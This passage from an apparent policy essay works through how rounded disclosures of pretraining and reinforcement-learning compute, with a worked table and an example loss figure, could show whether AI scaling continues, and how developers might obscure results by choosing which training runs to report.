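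Take the developer from the earlier example, whose first model used 1.8 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and 0.2 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. It would publish a total of 2 × 10^26, with 0.25 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. Readers could work out that pretraining used between 1.1 and 2.7 × 10^26. The second model used 8 × 10^26 operations in total, which the developer could have divided in either of two ways (all figures are in units of 10^26):

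| Actual pretraining | Actual reinforcement learning | Published total | Published reinforcement learning | Pretraining that readers can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 4.2 to 10.6 |
| 1.8 | 6.2 | 8 | 8 | 0 to 5.7 |

In the first case readers would know that pretraining had grown at least 1.6-fold. In the second they couldn't tell whether it had grown, shrunk or stayed the same, because when two rounded numbers are close, the rounding error can be as large as the difference between them. DIGIT could fix this by asking for separate rounded figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, which readers could add up themselves. The developer would then publish 2 × 10^26 for pretraining both times, and readers would know that it had at most doubled.

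Figures like these would settle arguments about how developers use their compute. If GPT-4.5 had used 5 × 10^26 operations and GPT-5 only 1.1 × 10^26, OpenAI would have published 4 and 1, and nobody would have had to estimate which model had used more. A few years of figures would show whether pretraining runs were still growing, and whether better benchmark scores had come with more pretraining or more reinforcement learning.

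Published compute figures couldn't show whether larger pretraining runs still lowered the loss as much as expected, because they wouldn't include the loss. A developer might publish 8 × 10^26 operations for a run that had matched its forecast or for one that had badly missed it.

If developers also had to report the loss, even the rounded compute figure could help test rival views of scaling. Suppose a believer in scaling and a sceptic both accept the corrected Chinchilla formula up to 10^26 operations, but the sceptic thinks returns have halved beyond that point. For a run published as 8 × 10^26 operations of pretraining, the believer would expect a loss between 1.858 and 1.863, and the sceptic would expect one between 1.869 and 1.872. The ranges don't overlap, so a measurement of 1.861 would support the believer's view despite the uncertainty about compute. The developer would have to measure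 the loss on text for which both sides accepted the formula and report it to three decimal places.

The choice of which runs to report could still reverse the result. Suppose the developer had trained two models of that size, one with a loss of 1.861 and another that stalled at 1.878, and had released only the better one. The average of the two is 1.8695, inside the sceptic's range. If the loss were reported only in the transparency report, the public would see only 1.861. To capture the other run, DIGIT would have to require an entry for every large run when it began and another when it ended. The Commerce Department's proposed quarterly notices came close to this, but under New York's law, reporting every run is the duty with the weakest connection to safety.
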